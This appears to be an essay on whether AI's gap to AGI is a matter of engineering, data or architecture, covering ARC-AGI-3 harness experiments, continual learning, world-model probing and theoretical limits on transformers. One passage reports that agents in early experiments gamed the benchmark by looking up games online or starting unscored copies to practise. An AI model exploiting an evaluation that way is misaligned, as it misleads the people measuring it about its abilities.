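Her design simplified the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier model with 27 million parameters. Its inventors had credited its success to two linked modules inspired by the brain, one slow and one fast. ARC Prize tested this explanation in August 2025 by replacing parts of the model. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of the original, so the brain-like structure had contributed little. Most of the benefit came from the outer loop, in which the model repeatedly refines its answer, and especially from using that loop during training.

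ARC Prize also found that the model had learned much less about puzzles in general than its score suggested. The model trains on the example pairs from the puzzles it will be tested on, in hundreds of recoloured and rotated versions. When ARC Prize left out all the other training puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the model's performance came from training on each puzzle's own few examples. That is impressive data efficiency in one sense, but the model can't attempt puzzles whose examples it wasn't trained on, or do any other kind of task.

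This result suggests that the missing algorithm might lie in how a network trains and corrects itself, which mattered much more here than the network's structure. If that also held for broader skills, developers could keep the transformer and change how it learns. However, a puzzle solver with 7 million parameters is too narrow to show that the result extends to those skills.

### Agreement with the critics

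The argument from the human case is that existing data and compute are enough if used properly, and that developers lack a learning algorithm. Many critics of present AI also think developers lack one, so the argument is less of a defence of present AI than it sounds. It does not support the plan of building a better harness around a finished model.

Byrnes, one of the strongest critics of language models, says in *Foom & Doom 1* that they will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to their data, training or software. He also says he won't argue for this claim there. The argument from the human case can't establish it, because it shows at most that a more efficient way of learning exists, and an inefficient method can still succeed if developers can afford it.

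The argument also leaves open whether the algorithm would need a different kind of network. Byrnes thinks the cortex's circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers. But Dreamer 4 uses a transformer to predict its world, and ARC Prize found that a transformer worked nearly as well as the brain-inspired design. If a transformer could run the missing algorithm, the shortfall would be an engineering problem by the test used here, though solving it might take a discovery as important as the transformer.

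Byrnes expects that no language model will ever write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, all without human help. If one did, he would be wrong about language models. The argument from the human case would still hold, but it would matter much less, because developers would already have an AGI and would want the brain's algorithm mainly to make the next one cheaper.

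## What better software around an unchanged model achieves

Nobody has yet found the brain's learning algorithm, but some engineers think developers can reach AGI without it. Vinci Rufus argues that models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini gain less and less from brute-force scaling, and that the engineered systems he proposes can do what none of their parts can do alone. The chip company NVIDIA, more moderately, treats the ability to keep working on a long task as a property of the whole system, in which the model matters enormously but is only one component.

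This claim is easier to test than the competing claims, because researchers can change the harness while keeping the model's weights fixed and measure how the score changes. Many recent tests of this kind use ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's latest benchmark.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can move in four directions, click on a cell, undo or restart, though some games allow only a few of these. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In an example from *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover every yellow target. The third level adds a mirror line that the player can move.

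Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" games for tests that the organisers run themselves, and 55 are for a competition, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on one of the systems that play them.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a* actions, the agent earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, capped at 1.15. Taking twice as many actions as people therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third counts three times as much. An agent that finishes only the first three of six levels can score at most 6/21, or 29%. A score above 100% on one level can make up for slow play on another, but no game can score more than 100% overall.

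Players need what they discovered on earlier levels to solve later ones, so the benchmark tests learning within a task. Because its weights are fixed, a model can use a discovery from the first level on the fifth only if the discovery is still in its prompt or stored where the model can look it up, and the harness controls both.

### What the standard harness threw away

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the semi-private games. ARC Prize studied 160 replays to find out why the scores were so low. The models often identified what a button did without working out the general rule, or mistook a game for a familiar one such as *Tetris* or *Breakout*. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second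 level required matching and pushing shapes, and the model never recovered.

These look like failures of reasoning. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had with the games to the harness, which worked like this:

1. The harness sends the model the latest grid, along with a record of its past moves and the brief notes that went with them.
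2. The model reasons privately and then chooses an action.
3. The harness carries out the action and discards the private reasoning.
4. Once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

On every turn, Sol therefore had to work out the game again without the plans behind its earlier moves. It also lost the moves themselves fairly quickly. A grid has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters can hold at most about 42 grids. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) counts nine public-game levels that take people at least 300 actions.

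OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the model's private reasoning in the conversation and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

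OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in its own products, so the standard harness put Sol in conditions it wasn't trained for. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize later found a larger effect on games it controls.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its reasoning

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide what to preserve in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results on the semi-private games at each reasoning setting, with the cost of each run.

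| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

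The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best score for each harness, and those scores come from different reasoning settings. With both harnesses at the max setting, the score rises from 62.7% to 98.6%. The model, games and reasoning effort are the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the harness. By the test used here, nearly all of the shortfall was an engineering problem.

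Reasoning effort matters a lot with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to redo it, and more effort per turn makes up for some of the loss. Oddly, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Without private reasoning, it may have done its thinking in the visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

Astra wrote those notes in an unusually compact, algebra-like shorthand that it invented for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

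With the Provider Adapter, Astra at the max setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, drawn from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could solve the games. It now thinks that a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once the model understands a game's mechanics.

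Astra was efficient in some respects, but not in cost. If the $17,332 paid for one attempt at each of the 55 semi-private games, each attempt cost about $315. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Adding one part at a time

The Provider Adapter changes two things at once, and more elaborate harnesses change many. Han and colleagues added parts in stages to the harness around GPT-5.6 Sol, using the public games.

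| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness with text grids | 13.33 |
| Pictures instead of text | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 |
| Two files for notes, with advice on using them | 70.05 |
| Every past frame stored for the model to inspect | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values for selected pixels | 99.00 |

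Pictures were not essential to the finished harness's score. When Han and colleagues went back to text grids, the score stayed about the same, although the model used more than twice as many tokens. A picture takes up about 308 tokens, compared with about 4,000 for a text grid, so pictures may have helped the early versions partly by leaving room for more history. The measured benefit of each part therefore depends on when the researchers added it.

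The largest later gain, 24 points, came from storing every frame and letting the model retrieve any of them, enlarge a detail or compare several. After one board reset, for example, the model retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns and used them to reconstruct the map.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory more directly by adding one file containing every observation, action and outcome to a coding agent that could already write notes and run programs. This raised the score by an average of 18 points across three frontier models. GPT-5.5's score, for example, rose from 24.0% to 41.2%.

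The file was useful only because the model could search it with programs. When GPT-5.5 could read the file but not run searches, it scored 23.1%, about the same as the original agent without the file. Text search raised this to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%. Some files were over 320,000 lines long, far too much to read on every turn.

More elaborate software helped less consistently. Rodionov compared four versions of a coding agent. In the simplest, the agent kept a written description of each game. In the most elaborate, it had to write a simulator of the game, simplify it and check it against everything the agent had seen. The most elaborate version scored highest in all four combinations of model and reasoning effort, but its lead over the simplest ranged from only 2 to 13 points, and it used about two to three times the computing resources.

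An accurate simulator doesn't guarantee good play either. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) repaired the simulator automatically whenever it made a wrong prediction. The simulator then predicted 88% of ordinary moves correctly, compared with 16% when Claude Opus 4.8 decided for itself when to ask for a simulator. Yet the score was 83% with automatic repair and 88% without it. They ran each arrangement only once, so the order might change in another run. Even so, a model can predict what every button does without knowing the goal.

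### Perfect scores for Claude Opus 5

Several groups have reached 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5. The human baseline for all 183 levels is 17,135 actions, and Opus 5 took 7,302 with VISTA and 6,641 with Tycho. NVIDIA reached 100% in 6,624 actions with AVO, a coding agent it had already used to speed up programs for its graphics chips. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor program that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. *Memento 3* (2026), another system that learns games by writing code, also reached 100%, with 7,518 actions.

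Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar result with an open-source toolkit for building agents. The company presents the setup as the minimal harness its customers already use, but the published code also borrows PRO-LONG's tools and complete game log. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts while playing the 25 games.

Both companies compare their results with Opus 5's official score, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives as 30.16%. This exaggerates the effect of the harness, because the official score is for the semi-private games, while NVIDIA and Strands used the easier public ones. Han and colleagues calculate that Opus 5 scored 40.68% on the public games with the Standard harness. This still leaves a difference of nearly 60 points, but the harness may not explain all of it. NVIDIA says that its run used a different reasoning setting from ARC Prize's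 and that its comparison with VISTA is not a controlled ablation, in which only one component changes at a time.

The public games were also available before the newest models came out, so developers may have trained those models on them, deliberately or not. Agents with tools can find shortcuts. In Rodionov's early experiments, an agent could discover a game's real name, search the web, or start a second copy of the game and practise without using up scored actions. He blocked these shortcuts before running his study. Astra's results on the semi-private games are therefore better evidence than any of Opus 5's perfect scores.

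It is also unclear which harness allows a fair comparison with people. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter, so giving a model Python gives it a tool they lacked. But they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so keeping the model's reasoning makes its conditions more like theirs. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

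### How much of a gap the harness can explain

The harness, meaning the software around a model, can account for nearly all of a gap in scores. With a better harness, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13% to 99% on the public games, and Astra at the max setting gained 36 of the 37 points it was missing on the semi-private games.

The most striking case may be GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43% with the Standard harness and 72.5% with Rodionov's simplest agent. The first score is for semi-private games and the second for public ones, but that can't explain most of the difference. Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones with the Standard harness, and Opus 5's scores differed by about ten points. GPT-5.5 may have seen some of the public games in training, but this is less of a worry for the older GPT-5.4, which still scored up to 54% in Rodionov's study. GPT-5.5's original score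 was a very poor measure of what the model could learn.

However, a good harness doesn't make every model score well. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a harness that saves useful routines and rewrites its own instructions as it plays. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.5% with it, compared with 8.3% in a rival harness, Hermes. Hermes finished more levels, 70 against 64, but took about 15 times as many actions on them as people did. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% in the same harness. In Rodionov's study, the four versions of the agent always scored within 15 points of each other when the model and reasoning effort were the same. Moving from GPT-5.4 at the lower effort to GPT-5.5 at the higher one raised their average score from 34% to 73%.

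The Standard harness is also less of a handicap for newer models. According to Karten, the best verified score at the end of June 2026 was 1.5%, by Opus 4.8. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra has since reached 62.7%. Better software around the model can't explain this rise. Anthropic hasn't said what produced Opus 5's gain, but The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible, in which case new training tasks may account for much of it.

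A developer can fix this shortfall in at least two ways, by building a harness that preserves the model's reasoning or by training a model to take good enough notes to manage without such a harness. The success of one fix doesn't show that the other is unnecessary, because the best results so far combine a recent model with a harness that keeps its history.

### From games to AGI

A good harness can evidently make up for fixed weights within a single game, despite Torrielli's objection. Rufus's conclusion requires much more, namely that better memory and tools would also close the other gaps between present models and AGI.

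The games are a favourable case for that view. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so an agent can write down a rule, replay its whole history against it and find every mismatch. The accountant's assistant with a house rule for dividing shared costs can't do this if the rule depends partly on a manager's judgement, or if nobody notices a mistake until the end of the year. Each game also has a definite goal, and the player finds out at once when a level is complete.

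The agent also usually loses what it learns between games. In most of these experiments, it starts every game with an empty set of notes, and the model's weights are the same after 25 games as before the first. Whether saved notes could ever replace lasting learning is a separate dispute.

Even modest changes to the games make them harder. When Han and colleagues rendered the same public games in three dimensions, VISTA's score fell to 84%, and it needed 20,640 actions, more than the human baseline for the flat versions. On a set of mazes and tangled lines, the harness raised Sol's accuracy from 41% to 63%, but over a third of the answers were still wrong.

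*NetHack* is a tougher test of memory. It is a dungeon game with random maps and permanent death, and a run can take tens of thousands of actions. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 five attempts in a row and scored each by the chance that a human player who had got that far would go on to win. With a complete log of the earlier attempts, the best of the five averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. The log nearly doubled the score, but the model was still a long way from winning. That could be a limit of the model or of this harness, and we can't tell which from a low score. In June 2026, the scores on ARC-AGI-3's official leaderboard were much worse than this.

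## Arguments that the architecture sets a limit

Critics who think present AI has an architectural limit point to how the networks work or how developers train them. They argue that models stop learning when training ends, predict well without finding the rules behind what they predict, and accumulate mistakes as they write. Some add that learning human-like thought from data is mathematically infeasible. If the flaw is in the transformer, another network trained on the same data could still work, but a flaw in learning from data would rule out nearly all of modern AI.

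### A model that stops learning

The argument about learning on the job runs as follows:

1. A deployed model keeps nothing it learns at work, because its weights no longer change.
2. In most jobs, people get better over months in ways that nobody can fully write down.
3. There is no reliable way to keep updating a model's weights without damaging what it already knows.
4. So present models can't replace people in most jobs.

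Patel made this case in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves, but the models didn't improve. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, under 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, and that collecting more data about those jobs wouldn't change that figure much.

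The main obstacle to updating the weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network learned earlier. Suppose a small model has two weights, v and w, and answers a question described by the numbers (x, y) with vx + wy. It has learned to answer (1, 1) with 2, using v = 1 and w = 1. A developer then trains it to answer (1, 0) with 3. Only v affects this answer, so training raises v to 3 and leaves w at 1. The model now answers the old question with 4 instead of 2. The weights v = 3 and w = −1 would get both answers right, but training on the new question alone doesn't change w.

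The model had room for both facts, and training on the two together would have produced weights that stored both. This is the idea behind rehearsal, in which developers mix old examples into the new training data. *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on learning during deployment, describes versions of rehearsal that store old examples and others in which the model generates them. It also cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow.

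In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting by teaching a small open model, Qwen3-4B, twenty invented facts one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Each update trained the model only on the newest fact. After the last update, they asked new questions about the first nineteen facts, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The model got 1% of the answers right when the training had repeated the same statement of each fact, and 46% when it had covered each fact in 24 ways, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

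Only the training examples differed, so by the test used here, much of the forgetting was a data problem. The variety helped mostly by making later training less destructive. In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more. The model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly if the ten came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% if they came as varied examples. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

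Some forgotten facts also left traces that later updates hadn't erased. In 54 cases where the model had learned a fact from repeated statements and later failed every question about it, it still assigned the original statement a higher probability than before training. Typically, 69% of the initial increase remained.

Still, 46% after twenty facts is poor, and a new employee learns more than that in a morning. O'Neill and colleagues also tried to stop successive updates from interfering with one another by making them act on separate directions in the network. This raised accuracy on the harder questions only from 44.4% to 46.7%, which is within the noise. But they tested small models and didn't retrain them on earlier facts, so better results may already be possible.

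### Notes instead of new weights

Writing information down can substitute for training a model on it. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact in the prompt, the unchanged model answered 91% of questions acceptably, though under more lenient marking. For a single fact, a note works much better than current training methods. GPT-6 Astra also used notes to get through unfamiliar games, writing them in a shorthand it invented.

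Notes are less useful when it is unclear what they should record. Patel found that a model writing an essay with him began to give good suggestions after he had rewritten about four paragraphs, but lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Claude Code summarises long sessions, and it would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it.

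In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that both problems have easy fixes. Patel could save examples of his rewriting and load them into every session, and the programmer could explain the reason for an improvement in a comment beside the code. Mowshowitz adds that employers spend years training some employees, and that nobody has put comparable effort into fitting a model to one job. He's probably right about the examples he discusses. But both fixes depend on a person noticing what the model needs to remember, while an employee usually notices this without help. As the notes accumulate, it also gets harder for the model to find the right one when it needs it.

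### Attempts to keep the weights learning

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to someone with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before the illness but can't form new long-term memories. In a transformer, the attention layers adapt to every new token in the prompt, while the feedforward layers, which hold long-term knowledge, never change after training. These are the two extremes of how often part of a network can update, and the paper proposes adding parts that update at rates in between.

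Behrouz and colleagues' model, HOPE, replaces the feedforward layers with a series of blocks that update at different rates. The fast blocks learn new information quickly but soon lose it, while the slow ones change rarely and retain what they learn. A slower block can partly restore knowledge that a faster one has lost. The researchers tested HOPE on learning new languages, adding new categories to a classifier and answering questions about new documents. They call the results promising, but HOPE is still far from an assistant that can learn an accountant's job.

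Test-time training instead updates the weights on the task at hand just before the model answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026) reports that the best open entry in ARC Prize's 2024 competition used it to score 53.5% on the first version of the grid puzzles, where scores had stayed below 20% for years. But the difficult part of continual learning is remembering old tasks while learning new ones, and a puzzle solver doesn't have to do that.

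Developers would have a reason to freeze a model's weights even if forgetting were no longer a problem. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a model's benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so any update makes all three out of date. A hospital or a bank might therefore prefer a frozen model. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without altering the file its developer released, but marks one of the eight steps in its argument as unproven.

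Greenblatt, replying to Patel, argued that reinforcement learning could work much as learning on the job does. A person notices what went well or badly and adjusts, and a model could do the same. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, expects developers to retrain models on records of their work, at first every week and later every day. He gave a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, whereas Patel gave the same odds by 2032.

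The argument from frozen weights is a good one against current practice and current ways of updating a network, but not against transformers, because O'Neill and colleagues improved from 1% to 46% without changing the network. It also can't count against learning from data, since the remedy is to let the model learn more. Behrouz and colleagues think a different structure is needed, and they could be right, but nobody has shown that a transformer with better training methods would fail.

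### Predicting orbits without Newton

A second criticism is that models may learn the wrong rules. Training rewards a model for correct predictions, however it arrives at them. If several rules fit the training data, the model may learn one that fails in situations the data didn't cover.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tested this with planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their paths. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. The force between two bodies is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

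Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position, which it did almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error). To find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, they trained it a little further to predict forces, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits. This should have been enough if the model already represented the relevant masses and distances, but its predicted forces were poor.

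The researchers repeated the exercise with the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that described the model's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When they gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

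The board game Othello gave a similar result. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal ones, but when Vafa and colleagues trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong. The wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones, so the model had learned only enough about the position to predict the next move.

Older recurrent networks also did badly on Othello, as did Mamba, a newer design that likewise carries forward a running summary. This points to training by prediction, rather than the transformer architecture, as the cause of these weaknesses. The training still helped with judging which player had more pieces. A transformer that had been through it was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for one that learned this task from scratch.

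### How to get Newton out of a transformer

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the failure came from how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, a transformer has no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, or that two words are related. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had recovered only a rough map of space, so it couldn't measure distances or use a law that depends on them.

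Both more data and fewer bins improved the map. According to the formula Liu and colleagues fitted to small models, going from 128 bins to 7,000 takes about 100 times as much data for a map of the same quality. In larger experiments, extra data brought diminishing gains, while cutting the number of bins still helped dramatically. The shortfall could therefore be reduced with more data or a change in engineering, and the engineering change took far fewer resources.

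The researchers next gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to the positions during training and varied how many past positions it could use. They then tested whether physical quantities could be read out of its internal activity. With 100 past positions, the model represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force only roughly (about 0.9). With two, it represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Predicting the next position with Newton's law takes only the current position and the one before it, so a model limited to those two has to work with forces.

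All of these models were transformers, so a transformer can represent Newton's law. But people supplied an important part of the discovery, because Liu and colleagues chose two positions already knowing the form of the law. They also showed only that the force was present inside the model. Vafa and colleagues ran a harder test of whether a model uses such knowledge when it learns a new task.

The model given more of the past, which therefore fitted ellipses, also predicted orbits more accurately because it was less sensitive to noise. A developer who judged the models by prediction error alone would have chosen the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one. This supports the critics of training by prediction, but also makes the original failure look more reasonable. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so ellipses fully described everything the model had to predict. Training that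 included colliding planets or passing spacecraft might have favoured Newton's law, although neither group tried that.

A small test of general-purpose models was also discouraging. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits of five planets with ten force values for each, and asked for the remaining force values. Most answers were poor, even though all three had certainly been trained on text about Newton. However, the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, and these models date from 2025.

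In November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and he called this very fundamental. According to the interview's title, AI is moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, so he evidently thinks research can fix the problem. Astra's efficient play in unfamiliar games is hard to reconcile with a dramatic gap in that kind of task, but Sutskever's claim covers much more than games.

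### Mistakes that pile up

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has argued that a system that writes one token at a time is bound to fail on long answers. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the answer never recovers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of e = 0.01 per token and an answer of n = 1,000 tokens, the probability that the whole answer is correct is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. For nine answers in ten to be correct, the error rate would have to be about one token in 9,500.

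The arithmetic is right, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a model misreads one question in a hundred and gets every token of that answer wrong, but makes no other mistakes. The average error rate is still 1% per token, yet 99% of the answers are perfect.

The other assumption is that a mistake is permanent. Suppose a model that has gone wrong notices and gets back on course with probability c at each step. Let p be the share of the time it is on course. In the long run, it goes wrong as often as it recovers:

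e × p = c × (1 − p)

So p = c/(c + e). With e = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the model is on course 91% of the time, however long the answer is. Reasoning models do correct themselves in this way. Patel noted in 2025 that o3 reacted to its own reasoning and changed direction when an approach wasn't working.

In the orbit experiments, Liu and colleagues gave a transformer 50 positions of a planet and had it generate the next 50, feeding each prediction back in as input. Small errors grew until the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding a moderate amount of noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the model learned to predict the right next position from a slightly wrong history. Vafa and colleagues' model was less affected. After 100 steps, its error was still about a thousand times smaller than if it had assumed the planet stayed put. Liu and colleagues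 suggest that its bins helped, since rounding each prediction to a bin removes small errors before they grow.

Most wrong moves in ARC-AGI-3 games can be undone, so the formula doesn't apply to them. If each of the 6,641 actions in one of Claude Opus 5's perfect runs had carried a 1% chance of ruining the run, the probability of success would have been about 1 in 10^29. The formula does apply when e is the chance of making an irreversible mistake, such as a fatal move in *NetHack* or perhaps paying a fraudulent invoice.

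LeCun's formula applies to any system that acts in steps and can't repair its mistakes, including a person dictating a letter that can't be changed, and not just to transformers. It is a good argument for training models to notice and correct mistakes, and for checking irreversible actions, but it doesn't show that step-by-step generation must fail.

### A fixed number of layers

There is a mathematical limit on what a transformer can do before it writes anything. The model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, it can process the whole prompt in parallel, but it can carry out only as many operations in sequence as it has layers, however long the problem is.

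In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that if the precision of a transformer's internal numbers grows only slowly with the length of the prompt, the transformer can't solve any problem outside a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. TC⁰ consists of the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when each gate may count how many of its inputs are on.

A person who follows a long list of instructions for rearranging five cups, reading them in order, only has to keep track of the current arrangement. But most computer scientists believe that the kind of fixed-depth circuit that can simulate one pass of a transformer can't work out the final arrangement for lists of every length. If they're right, the architecture prevents any transformer from doing it in one pass, whatever data it trains on. Merrill and colleagues later proved a similar result for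 Mamba and related designs, so replacing the transformer with one of those wouldn't remove the limit.

The limit disappears when the model writes out its intermediate steps. After each instruction, it can write down the new arrangement of the cups, so the next step needs only that arrangement and the next instruction. Each written token also adds another pass through all the layers. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the problem, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

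This proof guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Vafa and colleagues asked several networks to track a position on a line of five squares, a task simple enough for a transformer to do in one pass. They scored each network on how consistently it treated different move sequences that ended on the same square. An LSTM scored 0.78 and a transformer 0.48, where 1 is perfect. The transformer's difficulty was in learning the task, which the theorem doesn't explain.

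Writing out steps also takes time and gives the model more chances to make mistakes, so a long calculation still depends on its ability to correct itself. But today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps, and harnesses also let them run programs. The theorem rules out a transformer that answers every hard question instantly, but people can't do that either.

### Whether learning a mind is feasible at all

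In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but argue that nobody could produce a human-like mind by learning from data with a realistic amount of computation. If they're right, this limit would apply to every kind of network.

The argument assumes an engineer who can use any learning method and as many error-free examples of human behaviour as they want. The engineer has to find a program below a certain length that behaves as a person might. The standard is deliberately low, since the program only has to beat random choice by a non-negligible margin. Random choice succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|, where B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s.

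The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also quickly solve another problem, which is to tell from samples of inputs and outputs whether some short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Computer scientists have shown that this second problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems, called NP, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Unless such a method exists, the time needed to find the human-like program grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the situations.

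The weak point is the step from this general problem to human behaviour. The theorem is that no fast method works for every pattern of behaviour the samples might come from. Some patterns are impossible to learn, such as outputs scrambled with a good secret code. But Michael Guerzhoy objects in a 2024 reply that van Rooij and colleagues have no justification for assuming that human behaviour is as hard as the worst case. To repair the proof, they would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that any particular learning system learns some patterns more easily than others.

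Language models are evidence for Guerzhoy's objection. Predicting what a person will write next is a task of the same form, and models do it far better than chance, so at least one large part of human behaviour isn't a worst case. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that writing is only a small part of what people do. But they would then have to explain what makes the rest so much harder, and the theorem doesn't identify anything that would.

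This is the only one of the arguments that applies to all learning from data, and it is the weakest. It would apply equally to the alternatives that most other critics propose, because those systems also learn from data.

### What the critics would build instead

LeCun mainly objects to predicting every detail. A video of a busy street contains thousands of leaves whose movements nobody can predict, and a model that has to generate every pixel wastes computation on them. In 2022 he proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns its input into an abstract summary, and another predicts the summary of what comes next. Training also has to prevent the first network from giving every scene the same summary, which would make prediction easy but useless. The system then plans by searching for actions whose predicted results best meet its goals, much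 as model-based reinforcement learning does. LeCun left Meta to start a company based on these ideas. Researchers have built JEPA models from transformers, so he objects to what the network predicts and how the system uses the predictions, rather than to transformers themselves.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that language models learn to imitate what people would say, while an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen when it acts. He opposes learning from a fixed collection of human text and strongly favours systems that learn continually from data they gather through their own experience, with no separate training phase. RLVR goes some way towards this, but it starts from a model trained by imitation and ends before deployment.

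Gary Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Belova, Kansal and colleagues make a related proposal in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). They think that language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, which already have precise abstractions. For other fields, they would first build such abstractions, for example as networks of medical facts and their relations, and then use them to generate training examples for small specialised models. Although they present this as an alternative to today's approach, much of it changes the training data and keeps the language model. If it worked, it would be evidence that the missing reasoning was partly a data problem.

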